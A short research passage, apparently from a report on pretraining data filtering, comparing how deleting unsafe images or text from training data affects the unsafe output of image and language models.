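Unlike the safe-only language models, the image model trained without unsafe images was safer than the others, and removing those images did not measurably reduce picture quality. Fine-tuning on attractive, entirely safe pictures raised its unsafe rate from 16.6% to 25.3%, but the model remained safer than those trained on unsafe images. This is some evidence against a general rule that deletion backfires.

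The effect of deletion also varied by subject. The amount of nudity and sexual content in the output closely followed the amount of unsafe training data, while the amount of hate and self-harm content did not. Text filters likewise recognise pornography more reliably than hate, which depends more on context.

The exact rates do not apply to text, because a language model has no separately trained component to interpret its prompts. But combining harmless words into an insult should be at least as easy as combining harmless images into an unsafe picture. This is another reason to expect deletion to work better against specialised knowledge than against abuse.
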